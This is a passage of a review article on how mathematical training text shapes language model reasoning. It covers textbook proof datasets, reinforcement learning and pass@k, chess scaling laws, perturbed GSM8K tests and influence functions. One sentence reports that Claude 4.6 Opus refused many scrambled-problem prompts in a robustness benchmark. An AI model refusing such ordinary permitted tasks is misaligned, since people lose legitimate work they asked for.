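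With more of these derivations, the MATH score rose by 23.17 per cent and the OlympiadBench score by 47.78 per cent, while the GSM8K score fell by 6.29 per cent. Programming scores fell by only about 1 per cent. These percentages must be relative too, so a model starting at 10 per cent on OlympiadBench would have reached about 15 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that formal structure hinders a model on problems it can solve in plain language. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that text mainly helps with problems that resemble it.

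The gain on MATH is impressive for a change that added no mathematical tokens, but its cause is unclear. The classifier was about 97 per cent accurate at telling code from web text, but nobody tested whether it could tell good reasoning from bad. The passages it chose were more than five times as long as ordinary ones and were indented much more often. Some may also have come from the synthetic mathematics in the corpus, in which case a stronger model may have contributed to the gain. A useful control would be rejected passages of the same length and from the same sources.

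The OlympiadBench gain deserves less weight because code had such inconsistent effects on that test's scores. Zhao and colleagues did not vary how much of the ordinary text they replaced, and they do not claim that replacing more would help more. The losses on GSM8K suggest that replacing too much could eventually hurt.

### Proofs from textbooks

Nearly all these experiments measured final answers. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, October 2026) focuses on proofs. It presents TOME-Math, a set of 380,292 supervised fine-tuning examples drawn from 2,118 textbooks in 29 subjects. Slightly more than half the examples pair a theorem with a proof based on the book's own. The rest cover steps that the books skip, often with a word like "clearly". Language models looked for these steps and turned each one into a separate statement with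 a full proof.

The team set aside 64 books for testing, which left 364,631 training examples. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on these examples, and other copies of it on three public collections of problems and solutions. MiniF2F has olympiad-level problems and ProofNet has undergraduate theorems, and the models had to write proofs in prose for both. The mean in the table includes a sixth test of 145 short-answer questions.

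| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Tokens | Textbook exercises | MiniF2F | ProofNet | MATH | AIME 2026 | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 13.3% | 34.5% | 17.1% | 68.8% | 8.4% | 29.2% |
| OpenMath | 1.82 million | 368 million | 20.2% | 22.9% | 19.3% | 70.4% | 8.2% | 29.1% |
| MetaMath | 395,000 | 97 million | 28.7% | 40.7% | 22.6% | 71.2% | 10.0% | 34.6% |
| MathInstruct | 262,000 | 64 million | 35.9% | 52.1% | 32.9% | 73.1% | 12.0% | 41.1% |
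| TOME-Math | 364,631 | 171 million | 43.9% | 57.4% | 43.0% | 76.6% | 10.2% | 45.8% |

The ranking does not follow dataset size. OpenMath has five times as many examples as TOME-Math but barely changed the mean, which went from 29.17 to 29.13 per cent. MathInstruct, the smallest collection, came second.

The gain of 16.7 points over the untuned model probably overstates how much the model learned from the textbooks, because fine-tuning on almost any good examples makes a base model's answers more orderly. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their web-only model on 1 per cent of their problems, its average score rose from 19.1 to 23.7 per cent, mainly because it gave fewer inconsistent and repetitive answers. The 4.7-point lead over MathInstruct is a fairer measure.

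The largest gains came on proofs. On AIME, the score rose only from 8.44 to 10.19 per cent, and MathInstruct did better. The rise is about half a problem out of 30, well within the margin of error of about 8 points, so it is unclear whether textbook proofs help on such tests.

For the textbook exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed each proof eight times, and a proof passed only if no review found a serious error. Human experts who checked a sample rejected about 9 per cent of the proofs that had passed and accepted about 18 per cent of those that had failed. These error rates are low enough to support the 30-point gain on these exercises, but they make small differences between models hard to interpret.

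### What the models that wrote the examples contributed

Language models wrote much of TOME-Math. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced about 89 per cent of the theorem-and-proof examples, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini produced more than half of the gap-filling ones. The models also added explanation to their source material. One example comes from a graph theory textbook by Reinhard Diestel, which proves that in any network, the number of points with an odd number of connections is even. The book's proof stops after showing that the connection counts add up to an even number. The training example adds that even counts do not affect whether the total is even, so there must be an even number of odd ones.

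In an automated audit, fewer than half of the examples passed the checks for whether the source supported them. Another check found no word-for-word evidence in the source for 48 per cent of the examples. Their content therefore comes partly from the models, though this does not make the examples wrong.

Fang and colleagues also trained versions without the gap-filling examples or without the textbook order. Without the gap-filling examples, the scores average 41.3 per cent, almost the same as MathInstruct's 41.1. With all the examples in random order, they average 43.0 per cent. The lead over MathInstruct therefore seems to depend on the steps that models added and, to a lesser extent, on the order of the material. But removing the gap-filling examples also removed nearly half the data, so some of that loss may come from having less text.

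The team acknowledge that their comparison with the public collections does not isolate the effect of textbook structure. To separate the effect of the textbooks from that of the models, they could have the same models write the same number of proofs without the books. If those proofs worked as well, the books would have contributed little beyond a list of topics.

Two further results suggest that the fine-tuned models learned how to write proofs more than they learned new facts. When the team gave the untuned model relevant passages from each exercise's textbook, including gap-filling examples, its score on the exercises rose only from 13.3 to 17.4 per cent. Fine-tuning on other books raised it to 43.9 per cent. The team also trained models on one subject each and tested them on the other five. On average, these models scored 92 per cent as high as a model trained on the tested subject.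 If the models had mainly learned theorems, training on probability would have helped much less with topology.

### More of a good kind

The amount of text still matters when the text is well chosen. *More Data or Better Data?* tested LIMO and s1K, two small collections selected for difficulty and variety, and found only modest gains, which it attributes to their small size. OpenR1-Math-220K, which has more than 220,000 examples and also uses solutions from a strong reasoning model, raised the MATH score by 8.96 points.

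Fang and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of text more carefully. They trained a separate model on each of six subjects, with three amounts of text, and tested it on 50 exercises from other books in that subject. The table shows the average share of exercises that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. "Textbook order" means that models trained on early chapters before later ones, and on gap-filling examples before other examples from the same part of the book.

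| Tokens per subject | Books per subject | Random order | Textbook order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 million | 8 | 41.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.8 million | 16 | 42.5% | 49.0% |
| 2.4 million | 24 | 43.2% | 50.9% |

More text helped in both columns, but order mattered more. Models trained on the smallest amount of text in textbook order beat those trained on three times as much in random order. Training on the chapters in reverse was worse than random order.

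The larger amounts also came from more books, so the team ran another comparison to separate the effect of more text from that of more books. Taking 0.75 million tokens from 16 books instead of 8 raised the average score by 3.3 points. Taking 1.8 million tokens from 16 books had raised it by 3.6 points over the same baseline. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from the variety of books rather than the extra million tokens.

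## How mathematical text affects what reinforcement learning achieves

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested models right after training on the text or after brief fine-tuning. Developers of reasoning models then add reinforcement learning, which often raises scores a lot. This may widen or close the gap between two base models, so comparing base models can understate or overstate how much extra text helps. The outcome depends on what reinforcement learning does to a base model, and researchers disagree about that.

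### Sharpening or new skills

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning makes a model much more likely to find solutions it could already find occasionally, but does not enable it to solve new problems.

The evidence for this comes from pass@k with a large k. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 80 problems in a set of 100, and no chance on the rest. Reinforcement learning raises its chance to 90 per cent on 60 of those 80 problems but lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 then rises from 4 to 54 per cent, while pass@128 falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The model is far more useful in practice, but it can solve fewer problems at all.

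Yue and colleagues used six mathematics tests, from GSM8K to AIME, to compare base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with copies trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on GSM8K and MATH problems. The trained copies solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On a test of university-level problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

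Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the team read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. The base model solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. On AIME, the same was true for five of six problems, a very small sample.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning teaches models new skills by combining old ones. A model that can already compute f(x) and g(x) learns to compute f(g(x)). This ability carried over to a second task on which the model had never practised combining skills, provided it had already learned that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. They also report that, as k grows, the trained model's lead in pass@k shrinks on easy problems but widens on hard ones, the opposite of what sharpening would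 produce.

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Raising that limit takes better pretraining or, as Yue and colleagues found, training on a stronger model's solutions, which are also mathematical text. If reinforcement learning instead builds new skills from old ones, text has to supply the basic skills, and reinforcement learning can then teach many of the others. Yuan and colleagues recommend training in that order. On their view, more text about skills a model already has should help fairly little.

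### Learning to combine skills

Later experiments suggest that the result depends on which problems the model practises. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills only in separate problems. They often scored above 69 per cent on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks works better and also improves the individual skills.

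*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a 2026 paper, provides some of the clearest evidence against pure sharpening. Its model learned rules for rewriting strings of symbols, and the researchers knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts.

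However, practising combined problems is not always enough. The problems in *Select and Improve* (2026) link several calculations, each using the result of the one before. When supervised fine-tuning included some two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. But reinforcement learning on the longer problems brought no improvement if fine-tuning had covered only the separate calculations. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Perhaps the model almost never solved a three-part problem by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

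The training method makes this plausible. Most of the studies in this section use GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced with DeepSeekMath. GRPO compares each attempt at a problem with the average of the group, so a problem teaches the model nothing when every attempt succeeds, just as when every attempt fails. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each of n attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

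1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance of a mixed result in 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

If training on mathematical text raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.1 to 10 per cent, practising that problem in reinforcement learning is useful about 70 times as often. After a rise from 50 to 99 per cent, there is little left for reinforcement learning to add.

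### Chess as a test case

Measuring how pretraining affects reinforcement learning takes many complete training runs, which would be very expensive with large language models. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess instead, because small models can learn to play it reasonably well and a program can check every move. Their training followed the usual stages:

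1. In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The full corpus had 54 billion tokens, with four tokens to a move.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to write out several possible continuations of a game before choosing a move.
3. In reinforcement learning, they solved chess puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was right.

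The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models of four sizes, and fitted this law to the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the share of puzzles that the model solves in one attempt after reinforcement learning. The fit uses puzzles from the third and fourth of five difficulty levels.
- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games that the model did not train on.
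- N is the number of parameters and T the number of pretraining tokens.
- C is the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning.
- C_ref is a fixed amount for comparison, 10²⁰ arithmetic operations.
- f(L) is the score that the model reaches when C equals C_ref.
- g(N, T) is the amount that each tenfold increase in C adds to the score.

Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. With the constants that Shen and colleagues fitted, a model with a loss of 0.55 would solve about 14 per cent of the puzzles at C_ref, and one with a loss of 0.50 about 24 per cent. Models that were larger or pretrained for longer also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Ten times as many pretraining tokens added about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and ten times as many parameters added roughly 1 point. The higher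 score and the faster improvement are overlapping benefits, because f(L) is the score after a lot of reinforcement learning and so already includes the faster improvement.

The team tested the law on runs they had left out of the fit. Its predictions were off by about 1 point on average when they supplied the measured loss, and by about 2 points when they had to predict the loss too. When they left out all the runs with the largest of the four sizes, the typical error rose to about 5 points. Under the law, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score by the same amount, which cannot hold as scores approach their maximum. The law's estimates of the rate of improvement, g, are less reliable than its estimates of the level, f.

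The best share of the budget to spend on reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, rising from 5 to 32 per cent for the model with 20 million parameters. Under the fitted law, the best share is about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for one with 680 million, although shares close to the best did almost as well. This partly supports Silver and Sutton's expectation that learning from experience will matter more as systems improve. But most of the budget still went to pretraining on human games, and starting reinforcement learning early from a weak model was not worthwhile.

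Those shares are the best for pass@1. For pass@16, reinforcement learning did little for the larger models and sometimes lowered their scores slightly, as Yue and colleagues would predict, and more pretraining was often the better use of computation. But Shen and colleagues also examined the probability of every legal move and found more than sharpening. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These effects partly cancel out, so a flat pass@k score does not prove that a model has learned nothing new.

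### From chess to mathematics

Shen and colleagues then ran a smaller test on mathematical text. They pretrained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them from Nemotron-CC-Math and the rest from a general collection. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, the first after 10 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each version in the same way on about 860,000 worked solutions, then applied reinforcement learning on 24,900 problems from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection.

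As in chess, versions with more pretraining reached higher scores after reinforcement learning and improved faster during it. The rate of improvement rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so each doubling raised it by about the same amount. The final version was pretrained on about 140 billion mathematical tokens, slightly more than the 133 billion in the larger edition of Nemotron-CC-Math. Another doubling would therefore require either a second pass through the corpus or a lot of text from elsewhere.

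The test varied the length of pretraining but kept the share of mathematics fixed, so the last version was trained on about 20 times as much mathematics as the first and about 20 times as much of everything else. The extra mathematics probably caused most of the faster improvement, because in Shao and colleagues' experiment another 400 billion tokens of general text hardly changed a small model's MATH score. But their experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so the cause is still uncertain.

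### Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of mathematics in the training data. Their original model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, about 10 billion of them mathematical. A second model of the same size trained with another 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, mixed in throughout training. A third model had 4 billion parameters and trained on the original 50 billion tokens. They then applied reinforcement learning to all three and measured how much each improved on the MATH benchmark over its score before reinforcement learning.

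The extra mathematics made the improvement "substantially larger". The bigger model started from a higher score but improved no more than the original. The paper gives the size of these gains only in graphs, but it reports that with the added text, reinforcement learning alone matched supervised fine-tuning on MATH, which it had failed to do before.

This is the most direct evidence here that mathematical text increases what reinforcement learning adds. However, the second model also trained for 20 per cent longer, and there was no comparison run with 10 billion extra tokens of ordinary text. Longer training probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the model with four times as many parameters used far more computation and did not improve more.

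The result is also much weaker evidence for adding ordinary human-written mathematics than for adding synthetic text that resembles the target problems. The mathematical sources that Bansal and colleagues list total about 8.5 billion tokens. Most of this is web text that models had rewritten, and more than 1 billion tokens are solutions to problems in the style of MATH, the test they used.

In their other experiments, reinforcement learning needed little text to work on easy problems. It raised the GSM8K score from about 2 to 18 per cent after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, of which perhaps 800 million were mathematical. At that stage success depended partly on luck, since some runs from the same starting point barely improved. Results were reliable from 10 billion tokens onwards. Runs with 5 and with 64 attempts per problem ended up at similar scores, so more attempts did not make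 up for a worse starting point.

### Whether fine-tuning causes the sharpening

Bansal and colleagues also offer an explanation for the sharpening that Yue and colleagues observed. When they applied reinforcement learning to their base models, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, it raised pass@32, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the practice problems refines those solutions and explores less.

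That cannot be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found sharpening. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while the curves in Yue and colleagues' study often crossed only at higher numbers of attempts. Bansal and colleagues' base models were also trained on much less text, so they had more left to learn. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that sharpening appears on standard mathematics tests because pretraining covers that material well.

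Fine-tuning on written solutions can widen the range of problems a model solves more than reinforcement learning does. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned on about 23 different solutions per problem instead of one, fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning when models had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem. Among methods that used one solution per problem, averaging the updates from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at each step gave the highest success rate within 32 attempts, though it lowered single-attempt accuracy somewhat.

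Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took this further in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* by mixing fixed text with a model's own successful attempts throughout reinforcement learning. They also started using the worked solutions before pretraining had ended. With the same total computation, a model with 124 million parameters did better on reasoning puzzles when trained this way than when trained in separate stages, whether it had one attempt or 16. Text may therefore be useful during reinforcement learning as well as before it.

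### How small an exposure can be enough

Zhang and colleagues generated all their training text from templates so that they could fully control what the models were trained on. Each problem was a short story about, for example, animals in zoos or teachers in schools, and took between 2 and 20 arithmetic operations to solve. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of this text.

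In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with up to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning only sharpened performance on those problems, raising pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little because the model almost never solved them. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different problems, as the table of mixed results suggests.

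A second experiment tested how much pretraining text from a new setting a model needs before it can transfer its skills there through reinforcement learning. Almost all the pretraining problems came from one setting and covered every level of difficulty, while a small share were the simplest problems from another. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The model failed to transfer its skills to the second setting when that setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text. At 1 per cent, or about 100 million tokens, it learned to solve even 20-step problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

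The amount of text needed also depended on its content. In another version, the second setting made up only 0.1 per cent of the text, about 10 million tokens, but included problems of every difficulty. The model's skills then transferred well even when reinforcement learning included no problems from that setting. The same number of tokens of very simple problems had not been enough.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of harder problems in pretraining. A larger share always led to a better final model, but the gain from reinforcement learning was largest at 20 per cent, where pass@128 on the longest problems rose by more than 22 points. Above that share, the base model could already do more, and reinforcement learning added less. A developer who looked only at the gain from reinforcement learning would therefore have stopped adding harder problems to the pretraining text too early.

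The 1 per cent figure should not be applied to real mathematics, because the zoo and school problems use exactly the same arithmetic. A model trained on a lot of algebra and a little topology still has most of topology's ideas to learn. In real mathematics too, a model probably needs some exposure to the basic steps before practice can build on them.

### Reasoning data from the start

*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) tested the order of training on a larger scale, with 8-billion-parameter models pretrained on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline used only a general corpus, which already included mathematics and code. In the other models, question-and-answer data with worked reasoning replaced 20 per cent of that corpus. This data came from a large, varied set of 336 billion tokens, a small set of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples, or both.

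The table compares the models' average mathematics scores after fine-tuning on the small set. The last column includes two years of AIME, so it is not comparable with the one before it.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | GSM8K and MATH, before fine-tuning | GSM8K, MATH and AIME, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | 47.2% | 48.1% |
| Small set | 52.6% | 50.5% |
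| Large set | 75.6% | 60.8% |
| Both sets | 72.4% | 64.7% |

Doubling the fine-tuning data brought the baseline close to the model pretrained with the small set, but left it far behind the other two models. Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. However, they did no more than double the fine-tuning data, a modest increase for a model that had missed about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data.

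*Front-Loading Reasoning* (ICLR 2026) then applied reinforcement learning to the baseline and to the model pretrained with both sets. Across eight tests of mathematics, science and code, the baseline averaged 37.9 per cent and the other model 56.7 per cent. The paper's main result, an average gain of "19 per cent", is this difference in percentage points. On AIME 2024, the baseline scored 12.3 per cent and the other model 45.2 per cent.

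Akter and colleagues say the early advantage grows at every later stage, but their scores only partly support this. On GSM8K and MATH, the gap was 25 points after pretraining and 12 points after reinforcement learning. The comparison is rough because the testing methods changed, but the baseline seems to have made up about half the difference on these easier tests. On two tests of general knowledge, the baseline's average fell from 47 to 39 per cent while the other model's rose from 54 to 65. Part of the 19-point lead therefore comes from the baseline getting worse during later training.

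Models wrote much of the added data. The small set consists of long solutions from strong teacher models. The large set is in the style of fine-tuning data, is probably mostly synthetic too, and is only 56 per cent mathematical. The experiment is good evidence that training a model on worked reasoning early helps, but since the baseline's corpus already contained mathematics, it does not test whether adding more human-written mathematics would have had the same effect.

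### Threshold or multiplier

Mathematical text could act only as a threshold, so that a model needs a certain amount before reinforcement learning works and more makes little difference. It could also act as a multiplier, with more text continuing to increase what the same practice achieves. The experiments support both, and the calculation of mixed results suggests how both can be true.

Each problem has something like a threshold, above which the model succeeds often enough to learn from its attempts. A model can reach it on some GSM8K problems with well under a billion tokens of mathematical text, but needs more for MATH. Because a test's problems vary in difficulty, adding text gets the model past the threshold on more of them, and the average gain from reinforcement learning rises gradually. This gradual rise would look like the multiplier in Shen and colleagues' results even if each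 problem had a fairly sharp threshold.

The evidence is stronger for the threshold than for the multiplier, because Zhang and colleagues varied exposure directly and held the rest of training fixed. The evidence for the multiplier comes from two studies of models with about 1 billion parameters. One varied the length of training, and the other added mostly model-written text.

The multiplier should also shrink as a model masters the material. More school mathematics text will do little for a model that already solves school problems almost every time, with or without later reinforcement learning. Text should help most in subjects where the model rarely succeeds or narrowly fails. For today's strongest models, those are mainly in advanced mathematics, where there is much less text to add.

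## Whether models learn general reasoning from mathematical text

In subjects with little text to add, a lot depends on how far a model can apply what it has already learned. Researchers make three different claims about this:

1. Models reproduce solutions that they have seen. If so, more text helps only with problems that closely match something in it.
2. Models learn procedures, such as how to find the slope of a line, and apply them to new mathematical problems. If so, varied text helps with many problems that it does not contain.
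3. Models learn to reason in a way that carries over to other subjects, such as medicine or planning. If so, mathematical text is worth adding even for a developer with no interest in mathematics.

All three can be partly true, even of the same model.

### Changing a familiar problem

Researchers can test whether a model is recalling an answer or applying a procedure by altering a problem it may have seen. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made a set of problems with an added detail that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. The first and third rows below follow one of their problems, and the second is a made-up variation on it.

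| Version | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New names and numbers | Mia picks 31 plums on Friday, 40 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. | 31 + 40 + 62 = 133 |
| Irrelevant detail | The plain version, except that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. | 190 |

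A model that has learned the procedure adds three times Friday's number to Saturday's and gets the first two versions right, whereas one that had only memorised the plain version might answer 190 to both. On the third version, OpenAI's o1-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark called for subtraction. If so, the models misapplied a learned procedure rather than repeating a memorised answer.

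The team tested 25 models. The table gives the scores of four of them on the 100 original problems and on three kinds of altered problem.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
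| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Some researchers at the time used "reasoning gap" more narrowly, to mean the drop in a model's score from original problems to altered ones. When the names and numbers in the problems are changed, the gap is 7.9 points for Gemma 2 and 0.1 points for GPT-4o. The term implies that faulty reasoning causes the drop, which is disputed.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically, and they doubted that more data would help. When they fine-tuned a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, it improved slightly on such problems but got worse on problems with two extra conditions. Rodchenko and colleagues argued that reasoning is not mainly a data problem, citing o1's failures on altered problems.

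The fine-tuning experiment is weak evidence against mathematical text in general, because all 10,000 problems used to train the small model came from just 50 templates. By contrast, ZGCM-1's GSM-Symbolic score kept rising late in pretraining, on a much more varied mixture.

### How much of the drop was chance or arithmetic

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the open models. Only eight models' scores changed by more than chance would easily explain. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When Długosz and colleagues corrected for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant in only four of the eight models.

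When the models could write a short program to do the calculations, large numbers no longer made a significant difference. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic slips should not count as failures of reasoning. For only two models, Gemma 2 and the mathematical model Mathstral, they found no better explanation than that the models were repeating patterns from training.

Scores may have dropped even if the measured difference could be due to chance, because small drops are hard to detect with only 100 original problems, each worth a full percentage point. Scores fell for 22 of the 25 models in the original study, which would be surprising by chance alone, though larger numbers in the problems could have lowered scores for all the models.

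In response to a statistical critique, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. But they reject those assumptions because they think anyone who truly understood a question would answer every version of it the same way. That standard seems too strict, since pupils who know a method still make occasional mistakes. Variation between versions shows that a model is unreliable, but the model could be either recalling answers or making mistakes in applying a method.

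Neither critique explains the much larger drops on problems with irrelevant details. Długosz and colleagues did not test such problems, and they tested no OpenAI models and no model with more than 30 billion parameters.

### How models from 2025 and 2026 do

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on GSM-Symbolic and on GSM-Plus, an older set that also adds distractions and changes the operations. It then used language models to rewrite problems more thoroughly, changing the story and sometimes the relationships between the quantities but keeping the final answer. People checked every rewritten problem. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost compared with the original GSM8K.

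| Model | New names and numbers | GSM-Plus | Rewritten | Rewritten, with new names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 5.2 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 11.8 |
| Average of 14 model settings | 2.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

New names and numbers lowered most of these models' scores only slightly. The larger drops on rewritten problems partly reflect how Singh and colleagues chose those problems. Three other models tried each problem first, and the team discarded many of those that all three solved. The remaining problems were harder than the set they started with, so some drop was likely in any case.

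Some rewritten problems are also harder than the originals. In one version of a problem, a shopper spends all but $11 of $1,100. In another, 1 per cent of the money is left, so the solver has to work out the $11 first. A model could get the second version wrong because of this extra step, even if it had not memorised the first.

The team did find some signs of recall. A few faulty rewrites changed the numbers and made the original answer wrong, yet models sometimes still gave it. The team also rewrote problems from three tests outside mathematics. Scores fell by about 5 per cent on the oldest test, from 2022, hardly changed on one from 2024 and did not fall on one from late 2025. Recall would produce this pattern, since older tests have had more time to enter training data, but the three tests also differ in other ways.

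Newer models are better at ignoring useless information. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences on the same topic to the 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. When scores were weighted for how much the text had changed, o4-mini got 96.6 per cent, compared with 98.0 on the originals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 94.7, compared with 94.3. The older GPT-4o mini fell from 89.3 to 68.3. These sentences may be easier to ignore than a remark about small kiwis, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

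The same models did badly on problems with an impossible premise. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini identified the impossibility only 7 to 8 per cent of the time and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. The instruction to give a final number may have discouraged objections, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models usually did object when essential information was missing. It seems that a model can carry out a procedure correctly without checking whether the question makes sense.

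Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested models on harder problems in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They left the mathematics of AIME problems unchanged but scrambled the text, for example by reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to unscramble it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed well, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. Some open models lost more than half their accuracy.

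The open models could have suffered those losses without having memorised AIME. Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unaltered problems to solve in a row and marked only the last one. The open models' accuracy fell here too. Long stretches of earlier work seem to interfere with later reasoning, and unscrambling a problem's text adds such a stretch before the model solves it.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists cases where frontier models lost accuracy on altered versions of problems from a mathematics contest for AI systems. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such failures are.

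Recall explains only a small part of what recent models can do on school problems. If they depended mainly on remembered answers, changing the numbers would lower their scores by far more than 2 or 3 points. However, these tests cannot show whether a model could solve such problems without having seen many of the same type, because each altered problem still needs a familiar method.

### Tracing answers back to documents

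Another approach is to look for the training text behind an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two of the company Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ideally, they would have removed one document from the training data, retrained the model and measured how much less likely its answer became. Doing this for millions of documents is impossible, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

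I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

- I(x) is the influence of document x. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.
- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- f is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its answer, and ∇f describes how f responds to a small change in each parameter.
- L is the model's loss on the document, and ∇L describes how that loss responds to the same changes.
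- H describes how steeply the loss on the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse is used to estimate how far extra weight on one document would move them.

H is far too large to compute for models of this size, so the team approximated it and included only some of the parameters. They checked the method on a smaller set of fine-tuning data, where removing the most influential documents lowered a retrained model's accuracy more than removing random ones did.

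They then scored 5 million passages of pretraining text (about 2.5 billion tokens) for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered simple linear equations, the slope of a line through two points, and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential passages for 55 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the figures were about 7 per cent and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found steps of the solution elsewhere in the sample, in passages that had little influence, so the low figures were not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

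The influential passages tended to show a method instead. For slope questions, they included program code and textbook-style problems that used the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). With the larger model, such a passage was among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A passage that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whatever numbers they contained, which is good evidence that the models learned procedures.

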